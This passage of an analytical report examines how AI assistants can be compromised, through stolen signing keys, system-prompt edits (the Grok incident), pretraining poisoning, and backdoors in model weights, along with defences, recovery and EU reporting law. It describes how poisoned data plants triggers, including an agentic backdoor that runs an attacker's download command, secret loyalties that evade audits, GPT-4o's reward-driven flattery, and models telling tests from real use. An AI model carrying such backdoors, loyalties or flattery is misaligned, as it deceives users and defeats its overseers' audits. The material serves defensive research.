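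heise online's *Alleged malware* reports that after the May revocation, Macs with old versions of ChatGPT, Codex or Atlas warned that the app contained malware and moved it to the Trash, sometimes immediately after a restart. OpenAI had told users only that old versions might stop working and that macOS would block new downloads and launches. In *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, one developer wondered if Apple and OpenAI were feuding.

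Revoking a certificate creates security risks as well as inconvenience. AppleInsider's *If your Mac is saying the ChatGPT app is malware* recommends reinstalling the app from OpenAI. But someone who has just read that ChatGPT is malware may well search for a fix, and criminals buy adverts on such searches. False warnings also teach people to disregard real ones.

Waiting is worthwhile when

forced reinstalls avoided > chance that a thief has the key × extra infections during the wait × harm of one infection, measured in reinstalls.

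Suppose immediate revocation would force four million people to reinstall, but only 250,000 would still have the old version after a month. Waiting a month would then avoid 3.75 million reinstalls. If an infection is a hundred times as bad as a reinstall and there is a 5% chance that a thief has the key, waiting is better as long as the signature would let the thief infect fewer than 750,000 extra Macs. At a 50% chance, that threshold falls to 75,000.

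These numbers are invented, but even the lower threshold looks hard to reach with a program that Macs block by default. Waiting was probably right in both cases, though less clearly so after TanStack, because attackers had definitely taken some credentials. Like the earlier cost inequality, this one fits spies less well, since OpenAI's monitoring could easily miss a single victim.

OpenAI's argument also covers only Macs. Windows doesn't require ordinary programs to have a ticket like Apple's, and a signature can help malware escape early detection. OpenAI told Windows users they didn't need to do anything and gave no date for revoking the Windows certificate. If the attackers got the keys, the Windows key was probably more useful to them.

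### Keys that stay in hardware

A publisher can keep its private key in a hardware device that signs programs but never releases the key. According to its *macOS Notarization, Hardware-Backed Code Signing Keys, and Sparkle Code Signing Issues*, the security company Duo does this for its Mac software and also requires a passphrase, so stealing the device isn't enough to sign programs.

Keeping the signing key in a device that won't release it would have helped OpenAI most in May, since the stolen repository would have contained no usable key. It would have helped less in March, because malicious code inside the signing job might still have got the device to sign something, though it couldn't have taken the key. But OpenAI would then have had to worry about only that one job, not about a thief who could sign new programs for weeks. Quinn calls the setup "a bit tricky", but it seems worth the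 trouble for a company whose users would otherwise have to replace their apps.

Even if a publisher protects its own key, an attacker can impersonate it by stealing the key of a company that issues certificates. Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* reported in October 2026 that someone had compromised the private keys of eight certificate authorities run by eMudhra. Two of them issued code-signing certificates. Apple's software doesn't trust those two, but a thief with their keys could have created a certificate in another company's name for use on any system that did.

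### Valid signatures on malicious packages

The malicious TanStack packages carried valid signatures and a signed statement of their origin. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from a project that sets standards for software builds, explains how the attackers managed this:

1. They proposed a change to TanStack's code, which caused the project's own automation to run their program.
2. That program put altered files in a cache that the release job also used, much as in the method Khan found for attacking Cline.
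3. When the release job loaded the files, the attackers' code copied a login token from the computer's memory.
4. They used the token to publish and sign the packages as TanStack.

The signed statements correctly named TanStack's repository and release job as the packages' source, so anyone who checked them would have found nothing wrong. SLSA's stricter build level would have prevented this attack by separating caches and keeping signing keys out of the build's reach. Both jobs that published malicious packages had ended in failure, a simple warning sign that standard tools don't check.

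A signature proves which key signed a program, but not that the key's owner was in control of it at the time or that the program is safe. Adventures in Nodeland, whose author was a target of the same campaign, argues that a signed statement for the malicious version of Axios would have named the right maintainer. It recommends that a second maintainer approve each release of very popular packages. Attackers would then have to fool two people, but many widely used packages have only one maintainer.

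### Public logs of releases

Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived private keys. The publisher logs in with an existing account, signs with a key that lasts only a short time, and leaves an entry in a public log. When OpenAI added signatures to the Linux version of Codex, it chose Sigstore partly to avoid creating a private key. Because the signing key isn't kept, it can't be stolen later, but the TanStack attackers got around this protection by stealing the login token while it was valid.

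A log can also list everything a publisher means to release. Google keeps one for its own Android apps released after 1 May 2026. Google's *Android Security* states that any Google-signed app released after that date but missing from the log was never meant for release. The Hacker News' *Android Apps Get Public Verification* (2026) quotes Google describing a signature as "a certificate of origin" and the log as "a certificate of intent". Google adds entries separately from signing, so someone who stole only the signing key could not add a malicious app to the log.

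In December 2025 Google accidentally published a test package to the log, and its *Errata* explains that nobody can remove the entry. This is good evidence that Google can't quietly rewrite the log, but it also shows that the log can list packages Google didn't mean to publish. An attacker who controlled the whole release process could get malware listed too.

A log like this would have made a stolen OpenAI key less dangerous during the weeks before revocation, if somebody had compared suspicious apps with it. Few users will do that themselves. Anthropic publishes a signed list of hashes for each recent version of Claude Code, but to check it, someone who uses the standard installer on Linux has to download a key, compare its 40-character fingerprint and run several commands. Linux package managers check signatures automatically, which will protect far more people.

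The device can also refuse to trust software that isn't in the public log. Apple designed its devices to send certain AI requests only to servers that can prove they run publicly listed software, according to the 2024 announcement that Willison (2024) quotes. If phones and computers applied the same check to app updates, a stolen signing key alone would no longer be enough to get a fake update installed.

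### Signed model files

People who download a model and run it themselves also need to know that its files are genuine. The Open Source Security Foundation has a format for signing the hashes of all the files in a model's folder. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but that operators still have to arrange the check when they load a model. The check adds little delay if the hash is computed during the download. In the paper's tests, this added less than 0.1% to delivery time, while a separate pass afterwards added as much as 53%.

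Signing only a model's weights leaves its other files unprotected. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes attacks through these files, such as the template that wraps a user's request before it reaches the model. People often edit such files after the publisher has signed the weights. Signing the entire bundle and checking it when the model runs would prevent these attacks.

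Many people also run a different file from the one the developer signed. It is a smaller version, usually made by a third party, that stores the model's weights less precisely so the model fits on an ordinary computer. Whoever makes this version can sign it, but the signature doesn't prove that it has no backdoor. A user can check the file by repeating the conversion from the original and seeing if the result is identical.

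Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed model files and found that none recorded enough about the conversion from the original model to repeat it reliably. In a trial on four collections, they couldn't reproduce any of the main compressed files from the published information alone. After working out two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. The problem is therefore mostly poor record-keeping, and publishers could easily fix much of it. An exact match would still not show that the original model was harmless.

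## Changes to the model or its instructions on the provider's side

An attacker who can change the assistant on the provider's servers doesn't need to get a forged app onto people's devices, as one with a stolen signing key does, because every genuine app will deliver the altered answers. The three ways to change the assistant are editing the system prompt, planting material in the data that a future model will learn from, and replacing or retraining the weights.

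| What changes | Who could change it | How soon it reaches users | What a user might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Staff who may edit it, or an intruder in their accounts | Almost at once | Strange answers on one subject, if the edit is crude |
| Training data | Anyone who publishes on the web, for early training; staff and contractors, for later stages | With the next model, often months later | Nothing, until a trigger appears |
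| Weights | Staff who train or deploy models, or an intruder with their access | Within a day or two | A new tone or new mistakes, or nothing if the behaviour is hidden |

In *AI Integrity*, a policy analysis of this kind of tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider foreign governments the most likely attackers and rate employees as moderately likely. Engineers who train models handle the data and weights directly, and their work attracts less attention than an executive's. Executives can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need.

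Banerjee and Aarne expect little of this from ordinary criminals, who can make more money from ransomware or stolen data. That may underrate the danger from agents, since a ransomware gang would want a backdoor that runs any program on a user's computer, like one described below.

### Grok's system prompt, May 2025

On 14 May 2025, xAI's assistant Grok began answering harmless questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Gizmodo quotes xAI's explanation that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

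Users noticed the same day because the remarks appeared under questions that had nothing to do with South Africa. xAI published its explanation on Thursday night, less than two days after the change. It didn't say exactly when the change was reversed or name the person responsible. According to IT-Online, xAI said the change had violated its internal policies.

xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and whoever made this one got around it, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. The company promised additional checks, a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its prompts on GitHub. It had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

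Outsiders also couldn't tell how far the edit's effects went. Grok questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not said whether the edit was responsible.

The Grok incident shows that one person can alter a widely used assistant within hours. It is probably weak evidence of how quickly people would notice a subtler edit, because the resulting answers, like the slanted pension advice described earlier, could seem ordinary.

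### The flattering GPT-4o, April 2025

Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had made ChatGPT excessively flattering by mistake. This was an error, not an attack, but it shows how far a change to the weights can spread before the provider reverses it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, and finished the next day.
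- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of watching user feedback and internal signals, the company concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Most users of GPT-4o had the faulty version for about four days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The model complimented users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

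OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial but had gone wrong in combination. During one stage of training, a model produces answers, receives scores for them, and shifts towards answers that score well. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an assistant that agrees with them, and the new score weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping flattery in check.

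OpenAI's tests missed the problem for a similar reason. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so a staged rollout did not reveal the problem. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Banerjee and Aarne suggest that attackers could exploit the same ratings by getting an assistant to give slanted answers and then rating them thumbs-up. This is more believable after OpenAI's mistake, which showed that ratings can noticeably shift a model's behaviour. But the attackers would need enough accounts to outweigh the ratings of millions of honest users, and a provider could look for groups of accounts that give similar ratings.

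### Poisoning with 250 documents

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, mostly taken from the web. Post-training then uses smaller, more carefully chosen data to turn it into an assistant. An outsider can't easily alter the post-training data but can publish web pages and hope the provider collects them for pretraining.

Researchers had generally assumed that a poisoner must control some percentage of the pretraining data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights).

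The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a certain trigger string. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 such documents through the training data. They then measured how unpredictable each model's output was, to compare it with and without the trigger.

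The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 420,000 of the 13-billion-parameter model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the data, as an earlier study had assumed, would have to plant 260 million tokens.

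The result is solid for this backdoor, but making a model output gibberish gains an attacker little, and any user would notice it. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. When they planted a different one, which made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

Getting 250 documents into a provider's data is harder than publishing them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments posted on other people's websites. They used about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much open training data, and simulated the comments so as not to deface real sites. About 3.4% of pages had comments. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and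 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the usual filters for language and quality:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

An attacker who tried pages at random would therefore have to try about 190,000 to get 250 comments into the data. Choosing only pages with comments would reduce that to about 6,300, though some sites require a login and moderators would delete many of the posts. Automated posting could manage either number. But the comments averaged fewer than 40 words, and Souly and colleagues' documents each contained hundreds of tokens of poison, so 250 comments might well be too few.

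### Whether a backdoor survives safety training

In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that several kinds of safety training had failed to remove backdoors from models that became known as "sleeper agents". The researchers had planted the backdoors after pretraining, so it remained unclear whether backdoors created by poisoned web data would also survive safety training.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process by pretraining models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned data, then using only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent type a fixed command that downloaded a script from the attacker's website and ran it. The attacker could rewrite the script at any time, so that one command would give lasting control over what happened on the victim's machine.

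One of the triggers was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which stood for a particular company's computers. The attacker would not need to send the victim anything, because the victim's own request would contain the trigger. The most effective poison described the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a programmer's note about a routine repair.

The largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts that contained such a path. The figure was 92.0% after the first stage of post-training, so the later stages did essentially nothing to remove the behavior. Without a trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. Their scores on ordinary tests matched those of clean models, so a provider that tested only for ability would have no reason to suspect them.

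This attack needed far more poisoned data than the gibberish attack did. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training data, or about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a rarer trigger, the agent ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts. These results don't show that 250 web pages can take over a coding agent.

The two studies from 2026 also found opposite effects of model size. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the attack's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest. Graf and colleagues planted a milder bias, such as a preference for Boeing over Airbus, and larger models lost more of it in post-training. Their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. A memorised command may last better than a general preference. Neither team tested a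 model near the size of the leading commercial ones, so it is unclear which trend applies to ChatGPT or Claude.

### The public record

By December 2026, nobody had publicly documented an attacker covertly poisoning a mass-market assistant against its users. Researchers built or altered all the backdoored models in these studies.

The closest reported case involves DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the model later trained on, which let users bypass its safety rules. They rely on an account that Pliny co-wrote. Even if that account is right, the backdoor helped users get forbidden answers rather than turning the assistant against them, and Pliny announced it.

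The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring. *SilentCall* (2026) trained an agent to send out login credentials whenever the date in its system prompt fell in 2026. The agent's visible reply was the same with or without the theft, so its user would see nothing wrong. In a popular assistant, a date trigger would activate the backdoor for every user at once.

### Looking for a hidden trigger

Someone who has a model's files can search them for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on three regularities:

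1. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. With the right prompts, they will repeat fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger.
2. When the trigger is present, the model's internal activity concentrates on it and largely ignores the rest of the request.
3. Part of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact string.

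The scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The backdoors tested also had a fixed response, and Microsoft warns that the scanner does less well when the trigger leads to varied output, such as insecure code, which a serious attacker would probably want.

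The third regularity also has limits. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a backdoor triggered by the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as the most suspicious. These phrases would give an investigator a strong hint, but none of them set off the backdoor, so a search that relies on the model misbehaving could have missed them.

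Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors without running the models. These models were small, and the method failed on eight others that Khilar trained to hide the trigger from it, although traces remained in their weights.

It may be easier to catch a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites work in which simple classifiers used a model's internal activity to detect, almost perfectly, when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. A provider could run such a classifier on live requests, but nobody had trained those sleeper agents to evade detection. Users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can't run any of these checks because they don't have the models' weights.

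### Models loyal to one party

A secret loyalty is broader than a backdoor, which usually connects one trigger to one action. A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation while seeming to serve its user. Davidson and colleagues argued in 2025 that a small group could use such models to help it seize power.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first models with a narrow secret loyalty. They trained three models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit that politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it, and in at most 1% of those in which a different politician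 would have benefited.

The researchers then tried to expose the loyalty through conversation alone, as an outside auditor would. They questioned the models directly, gave them the beginnings of confessions to complete, and had them play both sides of a conversation. None of this worked unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, had more success with 56 models that had hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, including loyalty to a country. They gave an AI investigator ten guesses at what each model was hiding. The next table compares the results with those of the scanners:

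| Test | Hidden behaviour | What the auditor had | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Trigger with a fixed response | Model files | 36 of 41 models |
| Khilar | Trigger in small models | Weights only | 14 of 14 backdoors |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 14 kinds, from flattery to secret loyalty | Conversation | 35.5% of investigations |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | The same | Conversation and a tool that generates varied prompts | 58.0% of investigations |
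| Lamerton and Roger | Loyalty to one politician | Conversation | 0% of attempts |
| Lamerton and Roger | The same | Conversation and the politician's name | 0% to 17%, depending on the method and model |

Some of the *AuditBench* models flattered people or promoted themselves in ordinary replies, which an investigator can see without knowing where to look. An auditor is less likely to come across narrower behaviour. Access to the weights didn't remove this difficulty. Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator did better with the best conversational tools than with tools that read the model's internal activity.

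The usual objection is that this threat is speculative. Nobody has found a secretly loyal model that researchers didn't build, and Banerjee and Aarne themselves judge that current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme broadly for someone else, though that judgement may soon be out of date. Installing the narrow loyalty also took far more training data than installing a fixed trigger, about 60,000 conversations compared with fewer than 1,000 examples, and the loyalty often failed to appear in the longer audit conversations. An insider with enough access to do this could more easily edit the system prompt.

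The last point is not very convincing, because an insider who wanted lasting influence would have a reason to train a loyalty into the weights, where nobody can read it, rather than edit the system prompt, where any colleague who opens it can see the change. An AI company can also easily afford to generate sixty thousand synthetic conversations. A narrow loyalty is therefore technically feasible now, at least in models of moderate size, but a model that works out for itself how to serve a hidden master has so far only been predicted.

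It is also hard to define which of a provider's changes count as hijacking. Companies openly shape what their assistants say, much as newspapers have editorial policies, and a chief executive could describe an assistant's loyalty as a policy. Secrecy seems the best dividing line, since users can respond to a bias they know about.

### Controls inside the company

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person authorise each new model and each change to the training data, with logs of who approved what. This would help protect against a lone insider, but the Grok incident shows that a review process isn't enough if someone can bypass it. To prevent that, the servers would have to reject any prompt or model that lacked a second approval.

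Requiring a second approval is easy for a planned change and harder for an urgent one, such as OpenAI's late-night repair. It wouldn't have prevented the GPT-4o error, because OpenAI had weighed the testers' doubts and released the update anyway. It also offers little protection against an executive who can give orders to both approvers.

To protect the weights, a provider can record a hash of the approved model and regularly check that its servers are running exactly that model. This would reveal whether someone had swapped in a poisoned copy. It doesn't work during training, when the weights change constantly, and it doesn't help if the approved model was already poisoned.

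Filtering the training data addresses that earlier stage. Lamerton and Roger had a small commercial model rate 100 random training conversations, of which an eighth were expected to be poisoned. The model gave seven the highest level of concern, and five of those were poisoned. It probably missed more than half of the poisoned conversations, but finding one is enough to start an investigation. However, attackers can disguise their data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack whose examples got past an AI judge that knew exactly how the attack worked.

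Filters also have to be extremely effective to stop poisoned documents from the web. If 250 documents are enough to poison a model and a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to get 250,000 past the earlier stages. That is a serious obstacle for one person but perhaps not for a government, and 250,000 documents would still be less than a thousandth of a percent of a very large model's training data.

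Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check an agent's actions before they happen. Whatever the trigger, the agent eventually has to run a command, so the permission limits and confirmations described earlier also work against backdoors. They don't help when the harm is in the advice, as when a loyal model nudges its user towards one politician.

Using a second company's assistant as well protects against an insider at the first company, but it protects less against poisoned web pages because the two assistants share training data, as discussed earlier.

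### What outsiders can verify

When a company publishes its system prompts, anyone can check them for slanted instructions, and xAI deserves some credit for starting to publish its own. But the file on GitHub is only what the company says it uses, and someone who secretly changes the prompt on the server has no reason to update the public copy. Asking the assistant to recite its instructions is also unreliable, because it may invent them.

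Independent auditors could look deeper if providers gave them the weights and training data, but they would have to repeat their audits often. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year, so an annual audit would mostly have examined versions that users no longer had. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous behaviour go unnoticed before release.

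Server attestation is a way to prove which software a server is running. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the system behind the verifiable servers mentioned in connection with release logs, works roughly as follows:

1. Apple publishes a record of every version of the server software.
2. When a server starts, its hardware computes hashes of the software and signs them with a key that stays in the chip.
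3. The user's device compares the hashes with the public record, and encrypts the request so that only a server with matching software can read it.

If a chat assistant worked this way, and the hashes covered its system prompt and weights, an insider couldn't have changed the prompt at 3:15 a.m. without either publishing a new version or having users' devices refuse to connect. An attacker also couldn't quietly serve a different model to one person. Published prompts would be much more useful, because a device could confirm that the server was using them.

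This would be a considerable burden for a company that constantly adjusts its models and runs them on hardware from several suppliers. Users would also have to trust the chip's maker and the software on their own device that does the comparison. And attestation, like the hash checks above, can't detect poisoning that happened before the model's release.

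## Recovery, legal duties and insurance

In April 2025, OpenAI took about 24 hours to replace the flattering version of GPT-4o with the previous one, even though it knew which update to undo and had no intruder to remove. After an attack, a provider also has to find out what the attacker changed and whether they still have access, while people continue to use the assistant.

### The order of recovery

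The order of the steps matters because a provider that takes one too early may have to repeat it:

1. Stop distribution. The provider withdraws the bad release, or freezes the system prompt and model on its servers, and keeps copies as evidence. Marketplaces have to clear their stored copies too.
2. End sessions. A thief with a stolen login token may stay logged in even after the user changes the password. The provider has to cancel the tokens, including those that connect the assistant to mailboxes and other accounts.
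3. Replace credentials, working from computers the attacker hasn't touched. Otherwise the attacker can simply copy the new ones. (Signing certificates are an exception to the general hurry, since revoking one at once can disable genuine apps.)
4. Notify users through a channel the attacker doesn't control, which rules out a message from the assistant itself.
5. Restore a known good version and check its hash against a record kept elsewhere.
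6. Find the decisions and data that the attack affected.

Cline failed at the third step when it deleted the wrong publishing token, and an attacker used the one that was still active eight days later. Cursor made a mistake at the fourth step, when its first notice left out one of the two altered versions. The fifth step is easy to leave incomplete, because if someone has planted a note in an assistant's memory, a clean model will still read and follow it.

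Users can revoke the assistant's access in their mailbox settings, which works even if the assistant's provider is slow to respond. They should also change any passwords that were in their email.

The last step needs information that no single party has. Reed, Austria and colleagues explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) that developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers use them, and that customers, who know their own uses, may never hear about the failures. For example, a provider can list the hours when its model was compromised, but only a bank knows which loans it refused during those hours.

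### Why bad advice is harder to recall than bad software

A device can detect a bad program by its hash, and an update can replace it. Bad advice is harder to correct because users have usually acted on it or shared it by the time anyone knows it was bad. If an intruder slants an assistant's answers about pensions for a week, some users will move money in response, and others will paste the answers into reports or repeat them to relatives.

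To warn those people, the provider has to know when the change began and ended, which conversations touched on pensions, and which answers differed from what the genuine model would have said. Identifying those answers is especially hard because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

Outsiders can reconstruct very little of what happened to an assistant. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers questioned Claude Sonnet 5 every day and also asked for its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. It usually answered January 2026, but on six days in September it answered the end of August. On those days it also wrote longer comments and gave proposed reforms an average score of 3.41 instead of 3.67, although its scores for presidential actions hardly changed. Anthropic was probably serving a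 different model, and nothing suggests an attack. But a user of the chat interface could have noticed the change only by asking the model about itself.

Providers could make advice easier to recall by storing, with each answer, a hash of the model and system prompt that produced it. They would also have to keep the conversations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company requires 30-day retention of customer data for its Fable 5 model so that it can investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. Thirty days would easily have covered the edit to Grok's prompt, but not an intrusion that goes unnoticed for nine months, as the one in Orion did. Keeping data longer would help recovery but would also let a later intruder steal more of it.

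### When to switch an assistant off

Switching the assistant off stops most of the harm immediately, but every user loses the service. For an average user, it is worthwhile when

chance that the compromise is real × chance of harm per hour × loss > value of an hour's access.

The number of users cancels out, unless harm grows faster than the number of victims, as it can in the loss model above. Suppose an hour's access is worth five cents to each user, a hijacking costs its victim $500, and the evidence suggests a 50% chance of a compromise. The provider should then switch the assistant off if a real attack would harm more than one user in 5,000 each hour.

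Those figures are invented, and the value of access varies widely around the average. An hour's access is worth far more than five cents to a hospital that writes its notes with the assistant. Providers can often do better by switching off the dangerous parts first. Disabling payments and outgoing mail prevents much of the possible loss and still lets people ask questions, but it doesn't help if the attacker has changed the answers.

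### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The best test so far of suddenly losing a widely used AI assistant came from a government order rather than an attack. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security partners. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. A provider that couldn't tell compromised accounts from safe ones would similarly have to choose between shutting out all users and leaving compromised accounts active.

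Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, and later to the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers had therefore gained no protection by buying the same model through a second seller.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 on public code projects. In the three days before the order, 82.3% of the code changes they submitted with Claude's help named Fable 5. During the suspension, 0.9% did, and 74.6% named Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Most of the developers had switched within a day.

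Their work suffered little during the suspension. The share of their changes that projects accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5, relative to developers who had never used it (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). They submitted an average of 4.8 changes a day before Fable 5's release and 5.0 during the suspension, counting changes made with and without Claude.

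This is reassuring about losing one model, but it was an easy test because three days is too short to become dependent on a model. In a sample of changes from the developers Hua studied, the developers had accepted 95% of their own changes, so acceptance is weak evidence of quality. Only 26.9% of changes named Fable 5 after it came back, but this may not mean that people hadn't missed it, because the restored version flagged more harmless coding requests and passed them to Opus 4.8, and many subscribers had to pay extra for it after the first week.

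Gartner's *First Take*, a note for technology executives, called reliance on a single model "a fatal liability". Hua's results don't support a phrase that strong, but they don't refute the warning about relying on a single company, because everyone who moved to Opus 4.8 kept the same provider, login and stored conversations. An attacker inside Anthropic's login system could have forced the company to switch off Opus 4.8 too. Nobody appears to have studied how many customers moved to another company in June or how well they managed.

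### Fallbacks and portability

Gartner advised businesses to choose which substitute to use for each task based on the task's risk, rather than accept the provider's automatic substitute, and to pause work that can't tolerate lower quality. This advice is even more useful in a compromise than in an outage, because the automatic substitute may run on the same compromised servers.

*The AI Resilience Gap* points out that a fallback that exists only on paper is not a control. A bank that names its call centre as the backup for a chatbot has to practise the switch and have enough staff to take the calls, so it has no backup if it has already dismissed them. The paper also recommends connecting to models through a software layer that lets the firm change providers.

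Replacing the model still takes some adjustment. DesignRush's *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot* warns creative agencies that instructions tuned for Claude produce different writing when used with GPT, and suggests recording the tone, examples and limits behind each task. This is much easier to do before an emergency than during one.

To move to another assistant, individuals mostly need their conversations, saved memories and custom instructions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a machine-readable copy of data they have provided, but companies normally have a month to respond, so a copy requested only in an emergency may arrive too late. An export can also carry an attack to the new assistant, because a note planted by an attacker works just as well after the user imports it. Anyone leaving a compromised assistant should read through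 the saved memories before moving them, or start again without them.

### Who has to report what

As of December 2026, several European and British laws could apply to a compromised assistant:

| Law | Applies since | Who reports, and how quickly | Consumer assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | 11 September 2026 | The product's maker: a warning within 24 hours, details within 72 | Covered if the user installs an app |
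| EU AI Act, duties for the largest models | 2 August 2025 | The model's provider, "without undue delay" | Covered, if the harm is serious enough |
| GDPR | 25 May 2018 | The company responsible for the data, normally within 72 hours | Covered if personal data is exposed |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | 17 January 2025 | Financial firms: within 4 hours of judging an incident major, and 24 of learning of it | Not covered |
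| UK critical third parties regime | First suppliers, 13 July 2026 | Designated suppliers to financial firms | Not covered |

Of the relevant laws, the Cyber Resilience Act most directly covers these attacks. It requires makers to report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents that affect a product's security, and to tell affected users. An incident is severe if, for example, it could lead to malicious code running on a user's system, so a tampered release clearly qualifies. The Act treats an app and the servers it depends on as one product, so it probably covers many break-ins on the provider's side. It is less clear whether the Act covers people who use the assistant only through a website, because it generally leaves purely online services to other laws.

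The Act's reporting duty is hard to apply to prompt injection. If every new wording that criminals use counts as an exploited flaw, providers will file reports constantly, but if none does, regulators will miss many attacks on genuine assistants. Providers do not have to report counterfeit apps, because these involve no flaw in the genuine product.

The AI Act's duty to report incidents applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, explain that the Act presumes a model has the capabilities needed to fall into this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental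 rights. A voluntary code signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google adds reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. The theft of a million mailboxes would probably count as a serious incident, but a week of slightly slanted pension advice might never be reported, because nobody could identify a serious harm.

Hacker and colleagues argue that a threshold based on computing power can miss smaller models that are deeply embedded in important services. The EU's Digital Services Act instead bases its threshold on reach, placing extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Reach is the better guide for hijacking and impersonation, because an attacker gains more from a small model with a hundred million users than from a huge one with a thousand. But the Act's threshold applies to an assistant only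 if regulators class it as a platform or a search engine.

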